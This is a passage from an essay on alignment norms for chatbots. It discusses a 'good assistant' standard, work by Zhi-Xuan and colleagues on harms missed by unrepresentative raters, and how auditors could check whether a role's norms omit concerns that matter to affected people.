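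For general-purpose chatbots, the proposed standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's values. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It lets their values change without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests.

This would make some omissions much less harmful. An assistant that doesn't know someone's faith can ask what kind of condolence they would like, whereas a system that maximises an incomplete score has no reason to. But the assistant has to recognise that the person's faith might matter. If nothing in its training suggests that funeral customs differ, it may confidently write a secular condolence.

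The norms can also omit some concerns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most of the people judging harm are insensitive to antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people whom a given harm would affect most. To do that, developers must know what the harm is and whom it affects, so they still need ways to find concerns that nobody has listed.

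A norm such as "respect the interests of others" is vague enough to seem to cover everything. Someone who applies it to a request for a former colleague's address has to decide which interests count, and may forget one. The assistant's role does provide a domain that the developer can't choose freely, since it depends on what people use the assistant for. An auditor could then ask whether the norms for that role omit anything that matters to the people the assistant serves or affects.
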